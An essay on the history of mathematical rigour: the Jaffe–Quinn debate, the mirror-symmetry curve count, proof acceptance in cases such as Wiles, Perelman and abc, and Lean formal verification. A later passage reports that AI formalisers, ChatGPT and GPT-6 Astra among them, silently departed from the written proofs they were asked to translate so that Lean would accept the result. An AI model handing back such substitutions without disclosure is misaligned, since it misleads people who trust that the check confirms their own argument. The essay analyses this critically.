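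Physicists had already divided into theorists and experimenters. Europe had a separate community of theorists by 1900, and the United States developed one more slowly. Most mathematicians still both proposed results and proved them, but string theory was beginning to change that. It describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, and its distinctive effects involve energies far beyond any accelerator, so nobody could test it in a laboratory. But its calculations implied statements about knots and high-dimensional shapes that mathematicians could try to prove. Jaffe and Quinn thought that mathematicians had in effect become the string theorists' experimenters, without agreed customs for labelling guesses or sharing credit.

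They worried most about the reliability of published mathematics. Mathematicians can usually build on a refereed theorem without checking it again. Quinn later explained in *Cultural adaptation in mathematics and physics* why mathematicians need this reliability more than physicists do. A proof by contradiction starts from a doubtful assumption, derives something false from it, and concludes that the assumption was false. If one of the results used along the way might also be wrong, the contradiction does not show that the assumption was.

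Jaffe and Quinn also described how a subject can become a "dead area" when a famous mathematician claims a theorem but publishes only a sketch of the proof. Mathematicians don't give credit twice for the same result, so anyone who completes the sketch gets credit only for filling in details, whereas proving an acknowledged conjecture would have established their reputation. Others therefore work on something else, and the gap stays open. Jaffe and Quinn also feared that students would imitate the speculation without first acquiring the technical training behind it.

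Jaffe and Quinn's main evidence was historical. Algebraic topology took fifteen or twenty years to develop after Henri Poincaré's intuitive paper of 1895, and the Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation. They also named living mathematicians, including René Thom, Dennis Sullivan and William Thurston, whose unpublished proof for Haken manifolds they called a roadblock for many researchers. Jaffe had experienced one case himself. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a proof that phase transitions, abrupt changes like freezing, occur in quantum field theory. Two years later no proof had appeared, so Jaffe and two colleagues went back to the problem and solved it. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

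Jaffe and Quinn accepted speculation that was labelled as such. They praised the conjectures of Weil and Langlands, which were openly speculative and left the credit for a proof to whoever found one. They proposed rules to make this the general practice. Authors should either give complete proofs or say that the work is incomplete, and a major share of the credit for the final result should go to whoever proves it. Speculative papers should use "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and should include a word such as "speculative" in the title to warn people who see the paper only in a bibliography. Journals could then publish such papers, but they should print research announcements (short notices of new results) only if a journal had already accepted the full version.

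### Fifteen replies

The *Bulletin* printed the replies in April 1994. Its editor, Richard Palais, had sent advance copies of the article to the people it named and to others with known opinions. In *Editor's column*, Palais warned readers not to treat the replies as a referendum, because people who disagree with an article write to the editor, while those who agree congratulate its authors. Benoit Mandelbrot, who hated the article, reported that most members of the American Mathematical Society he had heard about seemed to admire it.

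The best-known objection came from Michael Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*. He agreed that mathematicians must distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but found the article's tone too authoritarian. He thought that new ideas are bound to be dubious at first, as Leonhard Euler's work with divergent series was, and that mathematics would stagnate if mathematicians refused to tolerate such ideas. He also disputed the rule about credit. Mathematicians still honour W. V. D. Hodge for the idea behind his theory of harmonic forms, although his own proof was faulty and better analysts repaired it.

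Mandelbrot accused Jaffe and Quinn of proposing a police state. He recalled that the French establishment had kept the probabilist Paul Lévy from teaching probability because Lévy's proofs were incomplete, although his intuitive results continued to give other people work. Armand Borel thought mathematics did not need pundits to issue prescriptions, since it corrects itself. The physicist Daniel Friedan asked for evidence that mathematics was suffering. He pointed out that a proof already earns credit if it is difficult or original or shows that the guess was wrong, and he doubted that routine proofs deserved more credit.

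The algebraist Saunders Mac Lane made the opposite criticism, that Jaffe and Quinn had conceded too much. In his view, a result is not mathematics until someone proves it, and a conjecture should be followed by a proof, not by more speculation. He also rejected the comparison of proofs with experiments, because experiments can mislead and he regarded a proof as eternal. He recalled discussing with Atiyah, in Riyadh in 1982, how each of them worked. Mac Lane started from definitions and Atiyah reached them near the end, but they agreed that the goal was theorems with proofs.

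Christopher Zeeman welcomed a clearer distinction between theorems and conjectures but deplored the idea of separate groups for each, because the best mathematicians had always done both. The historian Jeremy Gray warned that if speculation were labelled, good mathematicians might publish a guess without trying their hardest to prove it, when they were often the people most likely to succeed. He also noted that labels don't prevent honest mistakes, where the author and the referee both believe the proof is complete.

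Albert Schwarz, a mathematical physicist, wanted more labels and suggested four grades, from "pretheorem" down to "conjecture". In 1987 he had guessed that the Jones polynomial, a formula that helps to tell knots apart, could be obtained from quantum field theory. A year later Edward Witten supported the idea with a long heuristic argument that hundreds of papers then used. Under the proposed rules, the guess and the argument would both be "conjectures", which Schwarz thought absurd. Thom called labelling an excellent idea, but he teased the authors by proposing a cradle for living mathematics, a tombstone cross for work claiming eternal rigour and a temple for papers approved by high priests.

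Witten objected that the article understated the physical case for string theory, which requires gravity, whereas earlier quantum theories could not accommodate it. He did not discuss the article's rules. Karen Uhlenbeck pointed out that much mathematics without full proofs already existed, under the name of applied mathematics. She thought that a lack of breadth harmed more mathematicians than rigour did. Thurston rejected the single scale from speculation to rigour and argued for valuing understanding instead.

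Respondents disputed some of Jaffe and Quinn's historical examples. Thom confirmed that he had let his rigour slip after winning the Fields Medal in 1958, with eventually disastrous results. But Morris Hirsch replied that Poincaré had been as rigorous as he could by the standards of his time, had repaired errors when a young Danish mathematician pointed them out, and had worked in an age when fifteen years was not a long delay. Gray added that the Italian school's lack of rigour was largely a later perception. The examples show that vague proofs can cause trouble, but not how often, because Jaffe and Quinn chose cases where they had.

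At least eight of the fifteen explicitly accepted that authors should say which of their statements they had proved. They disagreed mainly about credit and about whether speculating should become a separate occupation.

### The rejoinder

Jaffe and Quinn replied in the same issue with *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994). They said that most mathematicians who had written to them were favourable, and that they had chosen the word "theoretical" because it sounded more dignified than "speculative". They agreed with Atiyah that suppressing speculation would be fatal, but could not see how labelling it as speculation would suppress it. They compared mathematics to a tree in which only the leaves and a thin outer layer are alive. In their comparison, the dead wood inside is the published literature, and a branch falls if too much of its wood is rotten.

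Jaffe and Quinn's best answer was to the objection that unreliable papers harmed nobody. They argued that few of the people who replied had been bothered by such papers, because they were powerful mathematicians who could pick out the good ideas and discard the errors. Most mathematicians, and people who read the journals decades later, have to rely on what is printed. If this is right, the people who replied were the least able to notice the problem.

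Thurston had given the example of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in June 1993, which experts quickly believed because of its general ideas, before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that in December the details were still inconclusive. The experts were right about the strategy, but the proof had a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994 with a further argument.

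### A count of 317,206,375

An episode from 1991 tests these positions better than most of the examples in the debate. A quintic threefold is the set of complex solutions of an equation of degree five in four variables, together with some points at infinity. Geometers wanted to count the rational curves of each degree on a typical quintic threefold. A rational curve is one that a single parameter can trace out, such as a straight line (degree 1) or a conic (degree 2). Hermann Schubert had counted 2,875 lines in the nineteenth century, and Sheldon Katz had counted 609,250 conics.

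Physicists cared because string theory needs ten dimensions, and six of them might form a tiny closed shape of this kind, called a Calabi–Yau manifold. Exchanging two of the numbers that describe such a shape makes no difference to the physics, so some physicists guessed that the shapes come in pairs with these numbers swapped, a relation now called mirror symmetry. The quintic has 1 way to change its size and 101 ways to change its equation, and its mirror has 101 and 1. Philip Candelas, one of the physicists, says in SMRI's *Oxford University mathematicians Xenia de la Ossa and Philip Candelas in conversation* (2024) that this was a weak argument that turned out to be right.

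A certain physical quantity for the quintic receives a correction from every rational curve, so nobody could calculate it without already knowing the curves. The matching quantity for the mirror has no corrections. Candelas, de la Ossa and colleagues (1991), in *A Pair of Calabi-Yau Manifolds as an Exactly Soluble Superconformal Theory*, calculated it there and translated the answer back to the quintic, which gave the series

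5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q<sup>2</sup> + 8,564,575,000q<sup>3</sup> + …

Each curve of degree d adds d<sup>3</sup> to the coefficient of q<sup>d</sup>, and the same amount to the coefficients of q<sup>2d</sup>, q<sup>3d</sup> and so on. The 2,875 lines therefore add 2,875 to every coefficient after the first. Subtracting this from the coefficient of q<sup>2</sup> and dividing by 8 gives 609,250, which is Katz's number. Subtracting it from the coefficient of q<sup>3</sup> and dividing by 27 gives 317,206,375, the predicted number of cubic curves.

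Two Norwegian geometers, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, were counting the cubics by an established method that needed a long computer calculation. They got 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the predicted number. Candelas remembers that algebraic geometers sided with Ellingsrud and Strømme, whose method they understood in principle, while physicists backed the prediction. Relations were already awkward, and he says that some mathematicians would talk to a physicist only with the office door closed, in case it hurt their chances of tenure.

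The geometer Herbert Clemens had conjectured that the count for each degree is a multiple of 125, which gave an independent reason to doubt the larger figure. The numbers 2,875, 609,250 and 317,206,375 are multiples of 125, but 2,682,549,425 is not. This was only weak evidence, because Clemens had also suggested, more tentatively, that the count is a multiple of the degree, and *Rational curves of degree at most 9 on a general quintic threefold* points out that the number of cubics is not a multiple of 3.

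Ellingsrud and Strømme then found an error in their program, and the corrected version gave 317,206,375. Clemens announced by e-mail that physics had won. According to an account quoted in Manin's *Forgotten Motives* (2014), this happened about a month after the two groups compared answers at a meeting in Berkeley. Candelas remembers the dispute lasting a year, perhaps because he counts from an earlier disagreement.

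This episode fits Jaffe and Quinn's comparison with physics surprisingly well, since mathematicians tested a theoretical prediction and confirmed it. But their first test gave a wrong result, and the physicists' heuristic argument helped to expose the mistake. Mac Lane's view that proof is eternal does not address this kind of error, because a rigorous method can still give a wrong answer if the program that carries it out has a bug.

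### What mathematicians proved, and who got the credit

Confirming one number did not prove the formula, which makes a prediction for every degree. Schwarz wrote in 1994 that mathematicians had checked so many of the numbers from mirror symmetry that doubt was almost impossible, but that everyone still wanted to know why the numbers were right. Before they could prove the formula, geometers needed a suitable definition of the count. They settled on Gromov–Witten invariants, weighted counts that stay the same when the equation of the threefold changes. Alexander Givental published a proof in 1996, but many readers found it hard to follow and some doubted that it was complete. Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau published another in 1997. People argued about who had proved the formula first, but geometers now generally regard it as established by the two lines of work together.

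The proofs also clarified what the formula counts. A typical quintic threefold contains 17,601,000 plane curves of degree 5 that cross themselves six times. Each adds 6 to the formula's number for degree 10, although it is not a curve of degree 10, so from degree 10 on the physicists' numbers are not simply numbers of curves. A similar discrepancy had already appeared in a prediction about elliptic curves of degree 4. Physicists gave 3,721,431,625, but in *Bott's formula and enumerative geometry*, Ellingsrud and Strømme found 3,406,875 fewer, because the physicists' figure included that many curves with singular points. Jaffe and Quinn could fairly cite this as the kind of correction that comes from rigorous work.

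Jaffe and Quinn would have been less pleased with how mathematicians shared the credit. The four physicists are still famous for the formula. Maxim Kontsevich, who had developed a rigorous way of calculating such counts, won a Fields Medal in 1998 partly for that work, but he is at least as well known in this field for a 1994 conjecture that proposes a deeper reason for mirror symmetry. Witten had already won the medal in 1990, although much of his influence on mathematics came from heuristic arguments. Provers have sometimes received more recognition. In 1992 the physicist John Cardy gave a heuristic derivation of a formula for percolation, the way a fluid finds a path through a random material. Stanislav Smirnov proved it for one important model in 2001 and won a Fields Medal in 2010, though people still call it Cardy's formula. Atiyah's view that credit depends on the relative importance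 of the idea and the proof describes these cases better than any fixed division of credit.

Mirror symmetry did not become a dead area either. Globeistan's *Mathematicians explore mirror link between two geometric worlds* calls it one of the most flourishing fields in mathematics, and Ellingsrud (2015), in *A mathematician among string theorists*, judged its effect tremendous on mathematics but perhaps not so great on physics. Jaffe and Quinn's own theory may partly explain this. Mathematicians assumed that a paper in a physics journal did not contain a proof, so they could still earn full credit for supplying one. Morrison (1992), in *Mirror Symmetry and Rational Curves on Quintic Threefolds*, a guide for mathematicians, says that the calculation "predicts" the number of curves, the word Jaffe and Quinn later prescribed. *Mirror Manifolds*, a physics review from October 1991, is less careful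 and describes the same calculation as having solved the problem.

The example favours heuristic methods because it is a famous success. Predictions that failed, or that nobody could test, don't get retold in the same way.

### What became of the rules

The rule about wording was closest to existing practice, and mathematicians still reserve "theorem" for statements with a proof. Quinn later wrote that many of them regard breaking this custom as misconduct. He thought the same behaviour was harmless in physics, where people rely on short arguments supported by calculations and expect to discard many published papers. Warnings in titles never became standard, and the name "theoretical mathematics" did not catch on. Mathematics did not divide into people who guess and people who prove, except that physicists still supply many of the guesses.

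Mathematicians did not adopt the rule against research announcements. Hirsch had defended announcements as the only way he heard about striking results outside his own fields, and in 1995 the American Mathematical Society started an electronic journal for them. Announcements matter less now because anyone who can distribute one electronically can distribute the whole paper too. Schwarz partly foresaw this, but he expected journals to stop printing most full papers as a result, which they have not done.

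Later writers have mostly found the debate more useful as evidence about mathematicians than as a source of rules. Exner (1996), introducing a Czech translation of some of the replies, observed that few replies take a simple position and that everyone has to find their own way of handling the tension. *How Are Programs Found?* (2016) values the exchange for showing how differently mathematicians see themselves. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) uses a theory of argument to explain the proposal. It says that people who publish speculation labelled as such are deliberating about what to accept for now, so the standards differ from those for a proof.

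Philosophers have also asked whether the mathematical successes support the physics. Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, argues that it would be a near-miracle if general physical principles led to so much correct and surprising mathematics and the theory built on them had no merit. Candelas agrees, and doubts that so rich a theory could have nothing to do with the physical world. Geordie Williamson, a mathematician who interviewed Candelas, suggested the objection that any true mathematics might turn out to have some bearing on physics. Rickles concedes that answering the objections to his argument requires philosophical commitments that are hard to accept. The count of cubics is good evidence that string theorists' methods can find true mathematics, but the count would be correct even if strings did not exist.

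## How mathematicians come to agree that a proof is correct

Ellingsrud and Strømme found the error in their count of cubic curves because physicists had a different answer. Most theorems can't be checked against a separate calculation, so other mathematicians have to read the proof. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process. An author tries an idea on colleagues, who look for holes in it. If it survives, the author writes it up, referees read it and a journal prints it. If the theorem is interesting, other people then use it, generalise it and find shorter proofs. Eventually nearly everyone believes the theorem, although few have checked it.

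De Millo, Lipton and Perlis cited Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and thought that hardly anyone paid attention to most of them. They also described an American and a Japanese group of topologists that had announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third group obtained the American result with a different proof, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider.

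De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were mainly arguing against attempts to prove that computer programs are correct. Such proofs are long and dull, so they expected that nobody would read, discuss or reuse them, and that nobody would have much reason to believe them. This prediction has held up badly, because mathematicians now accept some theorems on the basis of formal proofs that nobody has read, but their description of how people come to believe ordinary proofs has held up better.

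### Errors that readers find and errors they miss

Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 23 June 1993, in the last of three lectures at the Newton Institute in Cambridge. Kevin Buzzard, now a number theorist at Imperial College London, was then a second-year graduate student. He recalls in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that he found the first lecture incomprehensible and skipped the other two.

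Six referees divided up Wiles's manuscript of about 200 pages. Nicholas Katz took the third chapter and emailed Wiles over the summer whenever he did not understand a line. Wiles could usually answer quickly. Late in August Katz asked about a step that was supposed to limit the size of a certain algebraic object, and Wiles eventually realised that his argument did not do this. He admitted the gap publicly in December, and in September 1994 he and Richard Taylor found a way around it. Their two papers, about 130 pages in all, came out in May 1995.

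The process worked as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, but it depended on one reader who insisted on checking every step. Less famous theorems seldom get such a reader, and even famous ones may not get one. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

Vladimir Voevodsky's case is more worrying, because another mathematician had pointed out the problem. Around 1990 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in topology. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that it could not be true, but he did not identify the faulty step, and Voevodsky remained sure of his proof until 2013. He later wrote that readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. He spent his last years developing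 computer-checked mathematics, largely because of experiences like this.

Agreement among mathematicians is good evidence that a theorem is true, but the strength of that evidence depends on how carefully mathematicians have read the proof. A widely believed theorem may have had dozens of careful readers or almost none, and someone outside the field often cannot tell which.

### Perelman's sixty-eight pages

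Perelman posted three preprints on the Poincaré and geometrization conjectures, in November 2002 and in March and July 2003. They had 68 pages in total and left out many steps. He never sent them to a journal, so specialists organised the checking themselves. In the spring of 2003 Perelman lectured at several American universities and answered questions. Then three pairs of mathematicians wrote out the argument in full, in roughly 1,100 pages altogether: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but they could repair them all with Perelman's methods. In August 2006 Morgan told the International Congress of Mathematicians that Perelman had proved the Poincaré conjecture.

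The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its Millennium prizes required a solution to appear in a reputable publication and then win general acceptance among mathematicians over at least two years. In 2010 the institute awarded Perelman a prize although he had not published his proof in a journal.

In the autumn of 2026, three engineers, a group of mathematicians and a large number of AI agents produced a computer-checked proof of the Poincaré conjecture in Lean, about 2.8 million lines long (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026, *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*). The main phase took slightly more than two weeks and cost about $25,000. The agents followed Morgan and Tian's 2007 book rather than Perelman's preprints, so the computer checked an argument that people had already spent years explaining to one another. The mathematicians divided the book's argument into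 90 milestones, each with a formal statement that people reviewed. When an AI system failed to prove one of the background theorems, a mathematician reorganised the proof to make it clearer, and the system then succeeded.

### Proofs too long for one reader

Nobody could read the proof of the classification of finite simple groups as closely as six people could read Perelman's preprints. EMS Magazine (2026) quotes an estimate that it fills 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages, in some 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians, nearly all written between 1950 and the early 1980s. When Gorenstein declared the proof finished, the part on quasithin groups was an unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages, which turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith replaced it in 2004 with a new proof of more than 1,200 pages.

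Specialists kept using the theorem throughout those two decades. They could reasonably expect to repair the gap, because a missing simple group would probably have turned up in other work. They also continued to find smaller problems. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with a case that everyone had overlooked because of an old miscalculation about one group.

The specialists who understand the whole argument are growing old, and some have spent years making it possible for others to learn it. Aschbacher, Smith, Solomon and Richard Lyons wrote a 350-page overview, which Scientific American compared to CliffsNotes study guides. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) describes a separate project to rewrite the proof.

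Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was hard to check for another reason, its reliance on computer calculations. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. The proof Hales announced in 1998 consisted of about 250 pages of text and a large body of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who worked on it for four years. In 2003 they reported that they were "99% certain" it was correct but could not certify all the calculations, and had run out of energy to continue. The journal published the text in 2005.

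Hales was not satisfied with 99 per cent, so in 2003 he began a project called Flyspeck to turn the whole proof, including the calculations, into a formal one. He and about twenty collaborators finished it in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. In the process they found errors in the original proof, all of which could be corrected.

The formal version of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture is the best test of what De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said about formal proofs. Twelve motivated experts could not finish reading the original proof, and hardly anyone has read the formal version, yet it removed the remaining doubt. People believed it because small, heavily used programs had checked it. They still relied on a social process, in which many others had examined those programs instead of the proof itself.

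### The abc conjecture

This process broke down over Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture, which Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed in 1985. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor, and compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, these primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. The sum is unusually large compared with the product because 125 and 128 are high powers of small primes (5³ and 2⁷). The conjecture is that, for any fixed power greater than 1, only finitely many sums are larger than the product raised to that power.

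The abc conjecture would imply that x<sup>n</sup> + y<sup>n</sup> = z<sup>n</sup> has only finitely many solutions in positive whole numbers with no common factor, for all n ≥ 4 taken together. In any such solution, the distinct primes involved all divide x, y or z, so their product is at most xyz, which is less than z<sup>3</sup>. Raised to the power 1.3, that product is less than z<sup>3.9</sup>, and so less than the sum z<sup>n</sup>. The conjecture allows only finitely many cases in which this happens.

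In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They totalled more than 500 pages, used a theory he had invented, and relied on much of his earlier work. Number theorists held workshops on the proof in Oxford in 2015 and in Kyoto in 2016, but most participants still could not explain how the argument worked.

In March 2018 Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal later that year, and Jakob Stix spent nearly a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They then wrote a ten-page report rejecting it because of one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, which contains the inequality that yields the abc conjecture. To reach this inequality, Mochizuki compares sizes that he measures in several separate copies of the real numbers. Scholze and Stix argued that he must first specify how the copies match up, and that no consistent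 matching exists because some of the maps between copies multiply sizes by 1, 4, 9 and so on. Comparing sizes this way is like comparing prices using exchange rates that let a traveller change money in several countries in turn and come home with four times as much. Scholze and Stix said that allowing enough uncertainty to absorb the extra factors makes the inequality useless, and they thought that no small change could rescue the proof.

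Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified his theory into a different one. He insisted that the copies must stay distinct and that treating them as the same causes the contradiction. Scholze and Stix answered that they could see no reason in the papers why keeping the copies distinct should help.

The papers appeared in March 2021 in a journal published by Mochizuki's institute. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision to publish them. Scholze repeated the objection in a published review that year. By the formal standard of refereeing, the abc conjecture was now a theorem, but almost nobody outside a small group around Mochizuki used it as one.

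In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025), Kirti Joshi, a number theorist at the University of Arizona, claims to have answered every objection by Scholze and Stix. He considers the abc conjecture proved by his own papers and Mochizuki's together, but thinks Mochizuki's papers lack data that the theory needs and that his own work supplies. Neither side accepts his position, and Mochizuki and Scholze had both rejected earlier versions of his argument. Joshi's assessment is not independent, since he is judging his own proof.

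How other number theorists use the abc conjecture is better evidence of whether they regard it as proved. *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (March 2026) proves a result about the coefficients of Ramanujan's modular form, assuming the abc conjecture. Its authors also used an AI system, AxiomProver, to prove the result in Lean, and told it to assume the conjecture. They would have had no reason to make this assumption if they had regarded the conjecture as proved.

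Mochizuki wrote in 2025 that he favoured translating his theory into Lean. This could help, because Lean does not let anyone treat two copies of an object as the same without saying so. The translator would have to state exactly how Mochizuki compares the copies, and then prove the inequality in Corollary 3.12. A complete formal proof would persuade nearly everyone, including Scholze. A failed attempt would settle less, since Mochizuki could say that the translators had misunderstood him. No such proof has ended the dispute so far.

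### What a computer check establishes

In a December 2020 post on Buzzard's blog, Scholze challenged others to produce a formal, computer-checked proof of one of his own theorems. The theorem belonged to a theory he was developing with Dustin Clausen to make algebra work better with spaces that have a notion of distance. He had spent much of 2019 on the proof but still had small doubts about it, and he suspected that other people had not read the details. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the part that worried him most within six months and completed the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in July 2022.

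The team found no serious error, but they improved the proof when Commelin found a way to avoid one advanced ingredient. Scholze said the project had taught him what made his argument work. Because the statement of the theorem relied on thousands of lines of new code, the team also had to persuade people that their formal definitions were the intended ones. They did this by proving familiar facts about the objects they had defined. If a definition had been wrong, some of these facts would probably have been false.

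Such tests matter because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It is the claim that a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> never equals c<sup>n</sup> for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The claim is false in Lean because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

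Mathematicians would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a very short proof that proved nothing about Fermat's equation.

Definitions can go wrong in the same two ways. In the autumn of 2026 the start-up Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard reports that the file with the final statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to no infinite family. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved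 it. If one sporadic group were defined wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would almost certainly be false. But a proof would not reveal a definition that admits too many groups, since a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

In other cases the formal statement is correct but is not the paper's main theorem. Fewer than half of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Buzzard says that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture. It has since withdrawn three papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

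A reader also has to know which assumptions a proof uses. Mathematicians who use Lean normally allow three standard axioms. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which gave a proof of a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. It exploited a bug in how Lean cut pieces out of strings of text. For one extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled program gave the whole original string. Anything can be proved from this contradiction. The bug was not in Lean's kernel. The proof needed an extra axiom, which amounts to trusting the compiler, and Lean lists that axiom when a user asks which ones the proof uses. The developers fixed the dangerous part within hours.

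Lean users can run these checks with a tool called Comparator. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it confirms that a finished proof has the same statement as a reference file, uses only the permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. This relies on the kernel being correct, and Lean's developers had to fix an error in it in the summer of 2026. Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, lists an option to also run a second, independently written kernel, as Zhang and colleagues did for the Poincaré conjecture.

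Buzzard used Comparator on the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic's Claude wrote in August 2026. Anthropic says that the proof took 11 days and included 29,500 intermediate theorems, and that the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The proof has more than 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores, and the proof passed. He had already been 99.9 per cent sure of the theorem, and he says the check told mathematicians essentially nothing new about it. The check was valuable because it showed that machines could now check such long arguments, including papers that far fewer people have read.

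### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the equations of fluid flow can break down. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the argument in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce a Lean proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) gives the length of the written version as 166 pages and that of the Lean version as 616,000 lines. If the Lean statement matches the one mathematicians had in mind, the theorem is true.

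When Lean accepts a formal version of a proof, the written proof may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a school exercise that asks for a proof that x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is −1 at x = 0, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot instead returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1), which Lean accepted even though the original argument was wrong.

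This happens because of how AI systems produce formal proofs. A system drafts a translation and revises it in response to Lean's errors until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this procedure rewards staying close to the written argument, and if that argument has a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such departures in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in a lemma about undoing a derivative in a fixed slanting direction, for a function that repeats in two directions. Such a function is a sum of waves, and undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about |k|. To control m derivatives of the answer, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the original function. The terms then shrink like 1/|k|<sup>3</sup>, fast enough for their sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses m + 5 derivatives, so it establishes a weaker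 bound. The main theorem is unaffected, because the functions have derivatives of every order. The written bound may well be right, but Lean has not checked it, so anyone who wants to use it elsewhere cannot rely on the Lean proof.

The other departure is in the proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The written version bounds the effect of pressure using the difference in velocity near a point. In the Lean version, the bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies. The written proof relies on a published theorem about an operation on functions, while the Lean proof uses only a simpler case of that theorem, together with another inequality.

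Bastounis and colleagues say that OpenAI's written proof needs the same refereeing as any other paper, but they do not say it is wrong. When they asked a version of GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each discrepancy in about three minutes, though they found confirming such discrepancies by hand slow and delicate. They also prove that resolving every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result and should not discourage anyone from comparing a particular paper with its Lean code. Jiang and colleagues describe software that scores how well a formal statement matches its source. It can save reviewers time, but a high score does not prove that the two mean the same.

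Some mathematicians now disclose how their written proof differs from their Lean proof. A supplement to *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) explains that the Lean proof follows the written one at some steps and departs from it at others. It adds that an AI system has given the written proof a hostile review, but no outside person has reviewed it.

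A formal proof may also be clumsier than it needs to be. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) examined 96 of OpenAI's formal projects. About 40 per cent of the proofs would have been shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 per cent in Mathlib.

### Signs that experts look for early

Checking a long proof takes months or years, so experts have to decide whether to start. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a list of ten signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong. Several concern the mathematics, such as a method that would also prove something known to be false, or one that seems too weak for the problem. Others concern the writing, such as a paper that goes straight into technical details without presenting a new idea.

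Experts also look for signs that a proof is worth their time, and one of the best is a consequence they can check quickly. Perelman's first preprint contained a new theorem about Ricci flow that specialists could verify and use within weeks, long before they understood the whole argument. The theorem ruled out the cigar-shaped singularities that had blocked Hamilton's progress. Tao remarked in 2017 that Mochizuki's papers seemed to offer nothing comparable. As far as he knew, the shortest argument that used the new theory to prove an interesting result outside it was the 300-page proof of the abc conjecture itself.

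Experts also value an author who answers questions. Katz's emails exposed the gap in Wiles's proof because Wiles replied to them, and Perelman answered technical questions on his lecture tour. But willingness to answer isn't enough to produce agreement. Mochizuki replied to questions at length and spent most of a week with Scholze and Stix, but afterwards the two sides still disagreed about the same paragraph, and neither could state the other's position in terms the other accepted.

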